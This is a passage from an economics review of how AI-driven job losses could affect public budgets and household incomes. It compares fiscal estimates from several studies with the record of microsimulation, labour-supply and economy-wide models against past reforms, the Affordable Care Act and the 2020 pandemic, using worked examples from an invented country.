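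The RAND study by Price and Suresh starts from lost jobs instead of growth. They ask whether displaced workers find new ones and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost, which gives four scenarios. They run them for the displacement of all workers and of 10 per cent. With the two rates above, the mechanism looks like this if AI takes over work that earned 6 of the 60 in wages and costs almost nothing to run:

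| | Labour income | Capital income | GDP at current prices | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly prices, workers find similar jobs | 60 | 46 | 106 | 24.9 |
| Monopoly prices, no new jobs | 54 | 46 | 100 | 23.1 |
| AI at cost, workers find similar jobs | 60 | 40 | 100 | 24.0 |
| AI at cost, no new jobs | 54 | 40 | 94 | 22.2 |

These invented figures leave out the months people spend looking for work and the fall in their spending. Price and Suresh find that even if displaced workers eventually found jobs with similar pay, the budget would be hurt as much as in a recession. They estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour.

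The last row is in some ways the hardest for a household model. Output is unchanged but prices have fallen, so an unemployed person's benefit buys more. The government's debt stays the same in euros while its revenue falls, so the debt becomes harder to repay. Price and Suresh recommend that the government support total spending in that case, which goes well beyond tax and benefit rules.

RAND's researchers differ on how much federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Price and Suresh say that 84 per cent of revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes, and treat both as taxes on labour. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts the share from labour at two-thirds. The lower figure is the better guide because individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits.

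Both RAND publications emphasise highly paid jobs. Wenger expects AI to displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, and to affect people such as lawyers, analysts and software developers most. Their jobs matter greatly for revenue, but the effect of losing them on the whole budget is less clear. In the invented country, losing one job that pays 80,000 euros costs the state 21,000 in tax, while losing two that pay 40,000 each costs it 18,000. Once benefits are included, the single job costs 33,000 and the two jobs cost 42,000, so a study of revenue alone would wrongly rank the single job as the greater loss to the budget.

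### When revenue would actually fall

The think tank ITIF argues that such worries are exaggerated. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* uses a simple calculation to estimate how far the labour share would have to drop before American tax revenue fell below its starting level of about 4.7 trillion dollars. It assumes that the labour share starts at 57 per cent, that the economy grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, and that the government loses 17 cents in tax for each dollar of lost labour income. Revenue would drop below its starting level only if the labour share fell to about 52 per cent within a year, 47 per cent by the second year or 21 per cent by the tenth. ITIF considers this close to implausible, since the share moved mostly between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023.

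Because federal revenue is also about 17 per cent of GDP, a short formula comes close to these results:

*labour share after n years = 57% − (1 − 1/(1 + g)^n)*

With growth, *g*, of 4.5 per cent a year, the formula gives 53, 49 and 21 per cent. A rate that high must include inflation, so the test is whether revenue falls in nominal dollars. A government can pass it and still lose much of its purchasing power. After ten years, nominal GDP would be 55 per cent larger. If revenue stayed at 4.7 trillion dollars, it would fall from 17 to 11 per cent of GDP, while soldiers' wages and medicine prices rose.

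The calculation also errs in the opposite direction, because it subtracts the tax on lost wages but adds nothing for the profits that replace them. If the state taxed those profits at half the rate on labour, the labour share would have to fall by almost 9 points in the first year, instead of a little over 4, before revenue fell. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which the labour share drops by 15 points by 2030, would also fall just short, since the formula requires 16 points after four years. ITIF is therefore probably right that revenue in dollars would keep growing in all but the most severe shocks. That is compatible with the Yale result, because revenue can rise every year and still grow more slowly than the economy.

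### Thirty years of unchanged law

All these estimates hold the tax code fixed, and most household simulations hold benefits fixed too. Dynan and colleagues show how much that assumption can matter over a long period. In their first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output firms get from given amounts of labour and capital. GDP is about 16 per cent higher after 30 years, and everyone's income rises in proportion. They adjust CBO's long-term projection, in which federal debt grows from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP, using CBO's analysis of how faster growth affects each part of the budget. Debt ends up 39 points lower, at about 136 per cent.

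Only 2 of the 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 arise because non-interest government spending grows more slowly than GDP.

Several rules and projection methods produce this lag. Social Security, the American state pension, rises with wages until a person retires and with prices after that, so existing pensioners do not share in faster growth. Higher incomes make fewer people eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. CBO also assumes that extra growth does not change spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, for the first ten years. Spending that Congress approves annually, such as defence and education, falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056. CBO's usual method for such scenarios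 would have lowered it to 4.0 per cent, which Dynan and colleagues rejected as an unconvincing picture of current policy.

The same thing happens in the invented country if its tax threshold and benefit rise only with prices while pay rises faster. The amounts here are in today's euros:

| | Today | After 30 years, pay up 2% a year | After 30 years, pay up 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a typical worker | 40,000 | 72,500 | 97,100 |
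| Tax as a share of earnings | 22.5% | 25.9% | 26.9% |
| Benefit as a share of a working household's disposable income | 39% | 22% | 17% |

Without any new law, the income of a household without work has fallen from two-fifths of a working household's income to about a fifth or less. A static model would calculate this correctly, and a ministry might publish it as the effect of AI under present policy, but many voters would see it as a severe cut in benefits.

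Over decades, unchanged law is a poor forecast of policy. Dynan and colleagues also make this point, using American history. Federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, nor has spending on benefit programmes other than Social Security and the main health schemes. Defence spending has shown none for three decades. Politicians have repeatedly adjusted the rules to keep pace with the economy, so the improvement in the budget may be "at least partly illusory". If all spending other than interest kept pace with GDP, roughly 9 of the 39 points would remain. If Congress also cut taxes to stop revenue rising relative to GDP, about 7 would remain.

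Higher inequality increases the apparent gain. Debt falls by 49 points when all the extra income goes to the richest fifth, whose average federal tax rate was 25.9 per cent in 2022, compared with 20.6 per cent for everyone. Dynan and colleagues also have a scenario in which AI adds a full point to yearly productivity growth and all the gains go to capital owners in that fifth. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, report that debt falls by between 39 and 49 points in every scenario, so twice the extra growth reduces debt by no more than 49 points when the income goes to capital. If the state had taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would have fallen below its present share of GDP. Gordon and Patel attribute the largest reduction to job losses and a shift from labour to capital, but the scenario with no job losses and fixed shares already reaches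 49 points because the rich pay higher tax rates.

A sudden shock would create pressure to change the law much sooner than 30 years. Fortune (2026) reported a Yale Budget Lab study in which moderate use of AI raises labour productivity growth to 2.5 per cent a year, enough to slow the rise in federal debt relative to GDP and eventually reverse it. The rise reverses completely only if the government gives no extra support to workers displaced by AI. Third Way, a Washington think tank, cites a Yale estimate that AI could cut the deficit by 1.6 per cent of GDP, but only by 0.8 per cent after allowing for labour market disruption and spending on displaced workers.

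Household models could contribute most in cases like the third scenario of Dynan and colleagues, in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any time and those still employed make up the lost output. The study reuses the debt figure from its second scenario because a detailed estimate of benefits was beyond its scope. If one worker in the invented country loses a job paying 40,000 euros and people who already have jobs earn that money instead, total pay is unchanged. Tax on that pay rises from 9,000 to 12,000 euros, because the people now earning it have already used their tax-free allowances. But the state also pays the worker who lost the job a benefit of 12,000 euros, so it is 9,000 euros worse off.

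A modeller can run such a case under the present rules, and again with thresholds and benefits that rise with average pay. The second run still omits any new tax on capital. According to Axios, Congress might well consider one if AI were taking people's jobs and the deficit remained large. Assuming unchanged law can therefore make the budget look too healthy, because it leaves out new support for workers, or too weak, because it leaves out new taxes on owners.

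## How these models have done when checked against outcomes

Economists have mostly checked static models by comparing their figures for a past year with official statistics for that year, often after adjusting the data to agree with some of those statistics. A harder test is a back-test, in which they run the model on a past event using only the information available beforehand and compare the prediction with what happened. Anyone who simulates an AI shock needs a model that could pass a back-test.

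### Tax and benefit totals

*SWITCH*, written by the Irish model's developers, checks the model in detail. The table shows simulated spending on six benefits in 2019 as a share of the official figure. The revised weights correct the survey's shortage of employees.

| Benefit | Official spending (million euros) | SWITCH, original weights | SWITCH, revised weights | Irish part of EUROMOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
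| Contributory state pension | 5,603 | 89% | 90% | 163% |
| Child Benefit | 2,103 | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Disability Allowance | 1,706 | 115% | 90% | 105% |
| Jobseeker's Allowance (means-tested) | 1,629 | 101% | 57% | 92% |
| Working Family Payment | 397 | 66% | 58% | 20% |
| Jobseeker's Benefit (contributory) | 348 | 101% | 80% | 115% |

With the revised weights, estimated spending was between 90 and 106 per cent of the official figure for all but four of the benefits that the developers could report. The four exceptions include both unemployment benefits, which matter most when simulating job losses. The developers attribute the gaps mainly to turnover and seasonal changes. They take the weekly payments of people who are unemployed when interviewed and multiply them by 52, while official spending covers everyone who claimed during the year.

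Turnover cannot be the whole explanation. The revised model also simulates only about 85,000 people on Jobseeker's Allowance, compared with an official count of 124,000 at the end of 2019. The developers suggest that some of the missing claimants receive a different benefit in the simulation, such as the one for lone parents, and that others' incomes have risen since they applied. It is unclear whether the model would have a similar shortfall among people whose job losses are simulated.

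An accurate total can also come from errors that cancel out. EUROMOD's Irish component gets within 8 per cent of official spending on Jobseeker's Allowance, but it simulates 87 per cent more claimants than there really are, so its average payment must be about half the true one. Checking only spending would wrongly suggest that the model is good at identifying the unemployed. The model's survey data show what people received over the previous year, not what they receive now.

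Similar problems appeared in an earlier check of the whole European model. *Social Indicators and other Income Statistics using the EUROMOD Baseline* (Mantovani and Sutherland, 2003) compared the model's results for 1998 with national statistics and a European household survey. Mantovani and Sutherland traced the differences mainly to how modellers had updated older data and to people not claiming means-tested benefits they could receive.

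Economists call this failure to claim non-take-up, and it can be very large. SWITCH simulates 26 per cent more people with a card for free visits to a family doctor than official records show, and its developers cite an estimate that 90 per cent of those who qualify for the means-tested version do not have one. In the invented country, a lost job costs the state 21,000 euros if everyone claims the benefit. If one in five people who lost their jobs did not claim, the average cost would fall to 18,600 euros, and those people would have no income. Assuming full take-up therefore overstates a shock's cost to the budget and understates the harm to the poorest households.

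Household surveys often make people on very low incomes look poorer than they are, because these people under-report the benefits they receive. Simulations that assume everyone claims the benefits they are entitled to err in the other direction, so the true poverty rate probably lies between the two.

The effect of tax evasion on the results depends on what people tell the interviewer. Suppose a worker in the invented country earns 40,000 euros, declares 36,000 and pays 7,800 in tax. If the survey records the true earnings, the model overstates the tax by 15 per cent. If it records the declared amount, the model gets the tax right but understates the household's income by 4,000 euros. Employees have little scope to hide wages their employer reports, so this error could grow if many displaced workers became self-employed.

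These comparisons test whether a model describes an ordinary year correctly, but they provide little evidence on whether it would assign job losses to the right people in a simulated shock.

### Labour supply models and real reforms

Governments change taxes often enough for economists to test predictions of how people respond. Thoresen and Vattø (2015), in *Validation of the Discrete Choice Labor Supply Model*, tested a model against a Norwegian reform, completed in 2006, that cut the top marginal tax rate on earnings from 55.3 to 47.8 per cent. They estimated the model on data from 2004 and simulated the new tax schedule. They also estimated an elasticity from records of about a million workers a year from 2000 to 2008, by comparing people whose tax rates had changed by different amounts. After converting the model's predictions into the same kind of elasticity, they concluded that the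 model performed well.

Their summary figures allow a simple version of the comparison. Workers in the top third of incomes kept 51.0 per cent of any extra pay before the reform and 54.7 per cent after it, and their average week stayed at 38.9 hours. The middle third kept 61.8 per cent before and 63.1 per cent after, and their week shortened from 36.6 to 36.3 hours. If the top third's hours would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as the middle third's, the reform raised them by 0.8 per cent. The share of extra pay they kept grew by about 5 per cent more than the middle third's, which implies an elasticity of about 0.17. According to Ollonqvist and colleagues, the study's own estimates, which control for other differences between the groups, are below 0.1. The benchmark for judging the model is therefore also an estimate, and it depends on the controls.

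The test also covers only the conditions in which these models should do best. The change in incentives was small, and Thoresen and Vattø left out unemployed and self-employed people. A model could pass it and still fail badly when many people cannot find a job.

Britain's Working Families' Tax Credit, which topped up the pay of low-earning parents from 1999, was a larger change for those it affected. In a simulation published in 2000, Richard Blundell and three co-authors predicted that it would raise the employment rate of single mothers by 2.2 percentage points. Marco Francesconi and Wilbert van der Klaauw later estimated the actual rise at about 5 points. Part of the gap arose because the government made the credit more generous after introducing it. Thoresen and Vattø also note that other taxes and benefits for families with children changed at the same time, and that later estimates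 of the credit's effect vary widely. Economists agree that the credit drew single mothers into work, but it is hard to say how far off the prediction was.

People's responses to pay also change over time without any sudden shock. Statistics Norway's *Explaining the declining labor supply responsiveness of married women* (2024) reports that married women in Norway respond less strongly to pay than they used to, so a model estimated on an earlier generation would overstate their response today.

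### Predicting a policy that does not exist yet

A large AI shock might lead to policies that no country has tried, so the most useful tests are of predictions about something new. For example, before San Francisco's BART railway opened in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues used commuters' existing choices between cars and buses to predict that 6.3 per cent would take the train, and 6.2 per cent did. Discrete choice models of labour supply now use the same formula. But BART added an option, so this did not test how well the formula predicts choices when options are taken away, as they would be in an AI shock.

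Mexico's PROGRESA programme provided a test involving household incomes. From 1998, it paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The payments averaged 55 dollars a month, about a quarter of family income, a far larger change for recipients than an ordinary tax reform. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to go without, so researchers could measure the effect directly.

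Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using only families that had not received a school subsidy. Because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, they used differences in children's wages to work out how parents would respond to a payment for attendance.

For 12- to 15-year-olds in the villages with payments, the predicted and actual attendance rates differed by less than one percentage point. The model did worse for children who had finished primary school but fallen behind. It overstated attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys in this group, although the samples were small.

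The model predicted attendance better than it predicted the effect of the payments. The experiment's estimates of the effect for girls ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method, and the model's predictions were within or slightly below that range. For boys, the model predicted an effect about as large as for girls, but the experiment's estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The model still predicted boys' attendance accurately, possibly because two errors offset each other. Its attendance rates for this age group in the groups without payments tended to be a few points too low, so overestimating the effect could bring predicted attendance with payments close to the actual rate.

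Even so, few economic models have predicted the result of a new policy this well. Todd and Wolpin could rely on conditions that an AI shock would not provide. Schools had room for the extra children, the payments had little effect on the wider economy, and the families they studied before the programme closely resembled those who later received the money.

### American health insurance

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provides a national-scale test. It set up marketplaces where people could buy subsidised health insurance from 2014, and it extended Medicaid to more people on low incomes. CBO and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation predicted the results with a microsimulation model of individuals, families and employers, together with other models.

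In its own review, CBO compares projections from March 2010 and May 2013 with actual federal spending on marketplace subsidies and newly eligible Medicaid members:

| Projection made in | Spending in 2014 and 2015, compared with actual | Spending in 2016, compared with actual | People under 65 with insurance in 2016 (actual: 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high | 92% |
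| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high | 89% |

CBO projected the share of people with insurance almost correctly but badly overestimated the cost of the subsidies. It attributes most of the spending error to the economy and the behaviour of people and employers, and less to court rulings and changes to the law, even though in 2012 the Supreme Court let states decide whether to expand Medicaid.

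The marketplaces account for much of the surprise. In March 2015, CBO projected that an average of 21 million people would have marketplace insurance during 2016. KFF (2016), a health policy research organisation, reports that 12.7 million signed up, and it expected a little over 10 million to be enrolled at the end of the year, because some people never pay or later drop out. In January 2016, CBO cut its projection to 13 million. According to Young (2016), it lowered its projection for subsidised customers from 15 million to 11 million and for those paying full price from 6 million to 2 million.

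CBO expected many employers to stop offering insurance once their staff could get subsidies elsewhere. It projected that 6 million fewer people would have employer insurance in 2016 than without the Affordable Care Act. KFF's survey found no statistically significant change in the share of firms offering insurance, which was 55 per cent in 2014 and 57 per cent in 2015. Larger firms faced penalties for dropping insurance, and workers do not pay tax on employer-provided insurance. CBO knew about both incentives but misjudged their strength. A modeller predicting whether firms will use AI to replace staff or to help them faces a similar problem with much less evidence.

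Other people kept buying insurance directly from insurers, especially if they didn't qualify for a subsidy. This also helps explain why CBO was close on the number of insured people but wrong about marketplace enrolment, because many of the people it expected to switch to the marketplaces were already insured.

CBO also misjudged take-up in Medicaid, in the opposite direction. Banthin (2017), in *An Overview of CBO's Estimates of Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance*, explains that CBO raised its projections of newly eligible members by 1 to 2 million in most years, mainly because a larger share of eligible people were enrolling. Between March 2016 and September 2017, it raised its estimate of this group's 2018 cost from 71 to 76 billion dollars and cut its estimate for the marketplaces from 70 to 62 billion. These changes largely offset each other, so the combined estimate fell by only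 2 per cent, from 141 to 138 billion.

Using several models would not have solved the problem. The government's Medicare and Medicaid actuaries, RAND and the Lewin Group, a consultancy, also made estimates in 2010. CBO's estimates for 2014 and 2015 were much closer to the outcome than theirs. For 2016, its estimate was about the same as their average, and both were far too high. If AI modellers all use the same exposure scores and job-loss estimates, agreement between their results would be equally weak evidence that the results are right.

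### Long-run population models

Nobody can check a projection for 2070 yet, so economists test dynamic models by starting them in the past. In a small test of this kind, Todd and Wolpin's model predicted school attendance among 12- to 15-year-olds to within 5 percentage points when it started from families' circumstances in the same school year. When it simulated each couple's decisions from their marriage, 8 to 38 years earlier, its predictions were 6 to 10 points too low. Each simulated year starts from the results of the one before, so errors can build up even when nothing unusual happens.

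Todd and Wolpin describe an earlier test in which Keane and Wolpin estimated a model of occupational choice using data on young American men from 1978 to 1988, then used it to forecast the jobs of men aged 27 to 44 between 1989 and 1995. The model forecast white-collar employment better than a simpler statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version that assumed people ignored the future produced forecasts that were not credible.

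Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise studied a firm that in 1982 offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A model of people who plan ahead, fitted only to earlier data, predicted the departures better than a standard statistical equation. That result supports using such models to simulate early retirement after an AI shock, but workers at that firm could choose to stay, and workers displaced by AI may not have that choice.

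Other models match the data because their developers calibrated them to it. In the Finnish life-cycle model, Tanskanen set the value that people place on lost free time so that simulated employment rates agreed with observed ones. The match shows that the model can describe Finland's labour market in recent years, but not that it could have predicted it.

Alignment causes a similar difficulty. If modellers adjust a simulation each year to match official unemployment, the match is not evidence that the model is accurate. The size of the adjustment is more informative. If a model by itself would put unemployment at 5 per cent when the official rate is 12 per cent, the modeller has to multiply people's odds of being unemployed by about 2.6 on average. A chart of the aligned results would show a perfect fit, so readers would need a published record of the adjustments to see how wrong the model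 had been.

The aligned results can also be wrong about who is out of work. Suppose the invented country has 100 manual workers on 30,000 euros and 100 office workers on 60,000, and that past data imply unemployment rates of 8 and 2 per cent. Raising the total rate from 5 to 12 per cent by shifting the intercept gives about 19 unemployed manual workers and 5 unemployed office workers. If AI instead puts 5 manual workers and 19 office workers out of work, the total is still right, but the state loses 315,000 euros in tax rather than the 189,000 the model implies. Checking the unemployment rate of each occupation would reveal the error, unless the modeller had also used those rates as targets.

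### Trade agreements and economy-wide models

The best-known test of CGE models concerns the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994. In a 2003 paper, Timothy Kehoe compared the predictions of three prominent models with what had happened to trade by 1999. All three greatly underestimated the growth in trade and were poor at predicting which industries would be most affected. The model by Brown, Deardorff and Stern predicted that Mexican exports would rise by about 51 per cent relative to GDP, but they rose by about 241 per cent. It predicted a rise of about 4 per cent for Canadian exports, but they rose by about 53 per cent.

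Some of that growth had other causes, including changes in productivity and in Mexico's economy after its financial crisis of 1994–95, so the comparison overstates the models' error about the agreement itself. But Kehoe also found a weakness in the models' design. They scaled up existing trade, while much of the new trade was in products that the three countries had hardly traded before. If a country exports 1 million euros' worth of a product and the model predicts 50 per cent growth, the forecast is 1.5 million, even if cheaper access would raise exports to 50 million.

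The same weakness would matter for AI, because an economy-wide model takes the size of each industry from a year when AI services were still a small part of spending. Modellers could underestimate both the tasks AI takes over and the new work that develops around it.

In an earlier, more successful test, Kehoe, Polo and Sancho compared a model of Spain's economy with what happened after the country joined the European Community and reformed its taxes in 1986. The model matched the changes in prices and output across industries much more closely once they included two outside shocks, a fall in the price of oil and a poor year for agriculture. This supports the way the model links industries together, but no forecaster in 1985 would have known about those shocks. The test therefore supports using the model for conditional projections, but not for forecasts.

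In 2017, Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach reviewed newer models and found that they still poorly predicted how past trade reforms affected individual industries. They recommended using more detailed product data and better describing how agreements lower the cost of trade. The trade tests also provide little evidence about unemployment, because many of these models assume full employment.

### The 2020 pandemic

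The pandemic is the closest thing to a test of how well microsimulation handles a sudden, very large loss of work. Household survey results take a year or more to be published, so economists produced nowcasts, which estimate present conditions by combining older household data with the latest official figures.

Mike Brewer and Iva Tasseva estimated that British households' disposable income fell by an average of 6.9 per cent in April and May 2020, while GDP per head was 18.9 per cent lower than in the first quarter. They found that the government's new wage subsidy was the main reason incomes fell so much less than GDP, although higher benefits and the existing tax and benefit rules also helped.

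The British subsidy covered 80 per cent of the pay of employees who had no work to do, up to a limit. If the invented country introduced the same subsidy without a limit, a worker earning 40,000 euros would receive 32,000 and pay 6,600 in tax. The household would lose 5,600 euros of disposable income instead of 19,000, and the cost to the state would be 34,400 euros instead of 21,000. A simulation using the old rules would have overstated the household's loss more than threefold and understated the cost to the state by almost 40 per cent.

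In the United States, a projection that left out new policy got the direction of the change in poverty wrong. In April 2020, Zachary Parolin and Christopher Wimer of Columbia University projected that the poverty rate, after taxes and benefits, would rise from 12.4 to 18.9 per cent if unemployment reached 30 per cent. They left out the relief package that Congress had just passed. In June, the Columbia researchers projected a poverty rate of 12.7 per cent with the package and 16.3 per cent without it.

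The Census Bureau's survey later showed that poverty on this kind of measure fell from 11.8 per cent in 2019 to 9.1 per cent in 2020. Unemployment peaked at just under 15 per cent and then fell quickly, and in December Congress approved a second round of payments that the June projection could not have included. The Census Bureau estimated that the direct payments alone kept 11.7 million people out of poverty. If nothing else had changed, the rate without them would have been about 12.7 per cent.

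The April projection assumed an unemployment rate that never occurred and a law that had already changed, so its inaccuracy does not mean that the tax and benefit calculations were wrong. But many readers would have treated 18.9 per cent as a forecast.

In official British survey data, the poverty rate after housing costs fell from 22 per cent in 2019–20 to 20 per cent in 2020–21. This can't confirm or refute Brewer and Tasseva's estimate, because the survey figures cover whole years and the estimate covers two months. Interviewers also had to switch to the telephone, which changed who took part.

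The Irish check is more precise but a weaker test. SWITCH's simulated numbers of people on emergency payments and wage subsidies in August 2020 compared well with official figures by age and sex. But its developers had set the shock from official counts, so the agreement shows that they could reproduce job losses officials were measuring at the time, not that they could have predicted who would lose work.

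The pandemic resembles an AI shock in some ways. Many people lost work at once because employers had no use for their labour at the time, at any wage. Losses differed greatly between occupations, and existing benefit rules did not suit many of those affected.

The differences between the pandemic and a large AI shock may matter more than the similarities. Much of the pandemic unemployment was temporary. American unemployment fell to 6.7 per cent by December 2020, partly because firms recalled staff they had laid off, and wage subsidies in Europe kept people attached to their old jobs. If AI had permanently taken over the work, such subsidies would only postpone the job losses. The pandemic also hit young and low-paid staff in shops, hotels and restaurants hardest, while many AI exposure indices rank office work highest. Displaced office workers would lose more earnings and often have more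 savings, so their entitlement to means-tested support would differ.

In 2020, governments could also see the cause of the job losses and knew roughly when it had started. Parliaments approved large transfers within weeks, financed them by borrowing and expected them to end. AI job losses might arrive over several years, with politicians disagreeing about whether AI was responsible. Existing rules could then stay in force for much longer than they did in 2020, and a simulation under unchanged law might be a better guide in the early years than it was in the pandemic.

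### How errors change with the size of the shock

For the large Irish benefits outside the unemployment system, the simulated cost is usually within about 10 per cent of the official cost. Modellers know the direction of the error and have a good idea of its cause.

Errors in unemployment benefits, by contrast, matter more after a large shock, because those benefits become a much bigger part of the budget. Suppose a model of the invented country understates spending on the benefit by a fifth, about as much as SWITCH does for Jobseeker's Benefit. With 4 of 100 workers unemployed, the error is 9,600 euros, or 1 per cent of tax revenue. With 25 unemployed, it is 60,000 euros, or 9 per cent of a smaller revenue. The percentage error in benefit spending is the same, but the amount has gone from too small to notice to more than many governments' margin for error.

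Errors about behaviour may grow faster than that, since the assumptions also become less accurate. The Norwegian model did well on a reform that, on average, changed high earners' take-home share of extra pay by less than 4 percentage points. CBO made much larger errors when employers and millions of households had to respond to new institutions, and the trade models missed badly when trade in whole categories of goods grew from almost nothing to large volumes. Modellers of the pandemic faced the largest of these shocks, and their biggest errors came from the assumptions they had to make about job losses and emergency laws.

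None of these checks covers a lasting unemployment rate of 20 per cent, a fall of 15 percentage points in the labour share, or the division of new AI profits among households. They also don't compare the workers assigned job losses by an AI exposure index with the workers who actually lost their jobs, although the Irish results on who bears the losses depend on that assignment.

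## What would make a forecast of a large AI shock trustworthy

Payroll records and business surveys now cover more than three years since the release of ChatGPT, so economists can begin to compare the workers an exposure index flags for job losses with those who have actually fared worse. Readers can also test a published estimate if they know how the modeller arrived at it and whether anyone could later show it to be wrong.

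### Separating the shock from the tax calculation

An estimate of what AI will do to household incomes combines a claim about jobs, pay and profits with a claim about how taxes and benefits respond. If the modeller publishes the two separately, along with the model's code, anyone can later rerun the model with the actual shock and find out which claim was wrong.

Errors in the two parts of the model can partly cancel, so comparing only the final figures can make both parts look better than they are. In the invented country, if the model forecasts seven lost jobs and ten are lost, its estimate of the cost to the state is 63,000 euros too low. But if two of the ten people never claim the benefit, the actual cost is 24,000 euros lower than the model would calculate for ten lost jobs, and the forecast is only 39,000 euros too low.

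Many forecasts are too incomplete to use as a shock. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of the extra growth from AI, ranging from 0.07 to 30 per cent a year. Eight leave out the labour share and five include nothing specific about employment. A household modeller would have to invent the missing figures and could not reliably infer them from growth. In one of the 14, by Korinek and Suh, output grows by 18 per cent a year and everyone keeps a job, but wages fall by about 85 per cent.

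Readers should also ask whether the author believes the number. The highest estimate in Cunningham's list comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not expect American growth of 30 per cent a year over the next decade. The figure is a conditional projection, though it looks like a prediction in a table of forecasts.

### Running a back-test on AI itself

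An exposure index published in 2021, such as the one in the Irish study, was built without hindsight about generative AI. A modeller could therefore combine it with household data from 2022, predict which workers would lose jobs by 2026, and check the predictions against payroll records. If the index had no predictive value, the most exposed fifth of workers would account for about a fifth of the lost jobs. The model should also predict job losses better than a simple rule, such as assuming that employment in each occupation keeps changing at its pre-2022 rate.

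A modeller who tests a model on past events already knows roughly what happened and may keep adjusting the model until it fits. One remedy is to make every modelling choice using one country's data and then test the model on another's. Modellers can do the same on a larger scale with older shocks, such as the pandemic or the growth of Chinese imports.

### Finding the assumption that reverses the result

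Readers learn more from the value of an assumption at which a study's conclusion reverses than from how much the results change when the assumption changes, which is what most studies report. Suppose seven of the invented country's 100 workers lose their jobs and the other 93 get the Irish study's pay rise of 2.6 per cent. The job losses cost the state 147,000 euros and the pay rises bring in 29,000 in tax, leaving the state 118,000 worse off. The table shows how far each assumption would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the state to break even.

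| Assumption | Value in the main run | Value at which the state breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rise for those who keep their jobs | 2.6% | 13.2% |
| Displaced workers who find a job paying 30,000 | none | 94% |
| Tax on the wages that employers save | none | 64% |
| Displaced workers who claim the benefit | all | never (the state loses 34,000 even if nobody claims) |

Every break-even value is far from the value used in the main run, so the conclusion that the state loses money looks safe. But changing one assumption at a time can make it look safer than it is. If half of the displaced workers found new jobs, a pay rise of 7.5 per cent would be enough for the state to break even.

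In an example from Dynan and colleagues, CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by about the same amount. If rates did not rise, the fall in American debt after 30 years would be 51 per cent of GDP instead of 39. Letting spending keep pace with the economy changes the projection much more, so a ministry that tested only interest rates would have missed the projection's main weakness.

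### One shock, four kinds of model

Varying the inputs of a single model cannot test its structure. *Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (2024) makes this point about electricity planning, where studies often vary the inputs but rarely the structure. Energy researchers therefore run several models on the same scenario. The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University has organised such exercises for decades. In its 37th study, 14 models simulated how the United States could reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. *Policy implications of net zero emissions*, a paper from that study, explains that comparisons are difficult when teams use different scenarios or report their results differently.

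Slides by Weyant, of the same forum, describe its 36th study, which included the effect of carbon prices on households in individual countries. Huntington's *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* lists choices the organisers have to make, such as whether every team must start from the same baseline and which diagnostic cases to run.

Nobody seems to have organised a similar exercise for AI and household incomes, but the invented country can show what one would produce. Employers suddenly want 10 per cent fewer workers at the present wage. The models treat this in different ways:

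- The static model leaves ten of the 100 workers out of work all year.
- The labour supply model does the same, because the ten cannot choose jobs that no longer exist.
- The dynamic model gives each of the ten a 15 per cent chance a month of finding a job paying 30,000 euros.
- The economy-wide model lets wages fall, with employers and workers responding as in the workfare example. Wages drop by 10 per cent and 2.5 workers leave.

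The poverty line is 60 per cent of the original disposable income, or 18,600 euros.

| Model | Households in poverty at the end of the year | Average disposable income, poorest tenth | Average disposable income, everyone else | State's loss over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 10 | 12,000 | 31,000 | 210,000 |
| Labour supply | 10 | 12,000 | 31,000 | 210,000 |
| Dynamic | 1.4 | 18,300 | 31,000 | 116,000 |
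| Economy-wide | 2.5 | 24,200 | 28,200 | 170,000 |

The largest estimate of the state's loss is less than twice the smallest, but the largest estimate of poverty is seven times the smallest. A finance minister could plan around that range of costs, but a minister responsible for poverty would first have to find out how quickly people return to work and whether pay falls.

The agreement between the first two rows does not add confidence, because the labour supply model changes the result only when incentives change. It would make a difference if the exercise also raised the benefit. A useful test is to switch off what each model adds. With no chance of finding work in the dynamic model and fixed wages in the economy-wide one, both should return to 210,000. If one did not, it must apply the tax or benefit rules differently. Electricity modellers who ran four open-source American models on identical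 data traced some of the remaining differences to details as small as how full a battery was at the start and end of the simulated period. Household models probably contain many details of this kind, such as whether a benefit depends on monthly or annual income.

A real exercise could use Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 as the common shock, since they already specify output, unemployment, pay and the labour share. The economy-wide teams would start from the assumptions about tasks, and the household teams from the resulting jobs, wages and profits. The organisers would have to add assumptions about which occupations lose jobs and who owns the extra capital. They should also include a scenario in which exposed occupations grow, because some economists who reviewed the Anthropic model questioned whether those occupations would shrink.

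Every team would then report disposable income for each tenth of the population, revenue including corporation tax, and poverty against a fixed line. Teams would also have to rank households by income both before and after the shock, and publish their code. Most cannot publish confidential survey records, but they can publish results for a set of made-up households, which lets outsiders check the calculations line by line.

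### What employment data show so far

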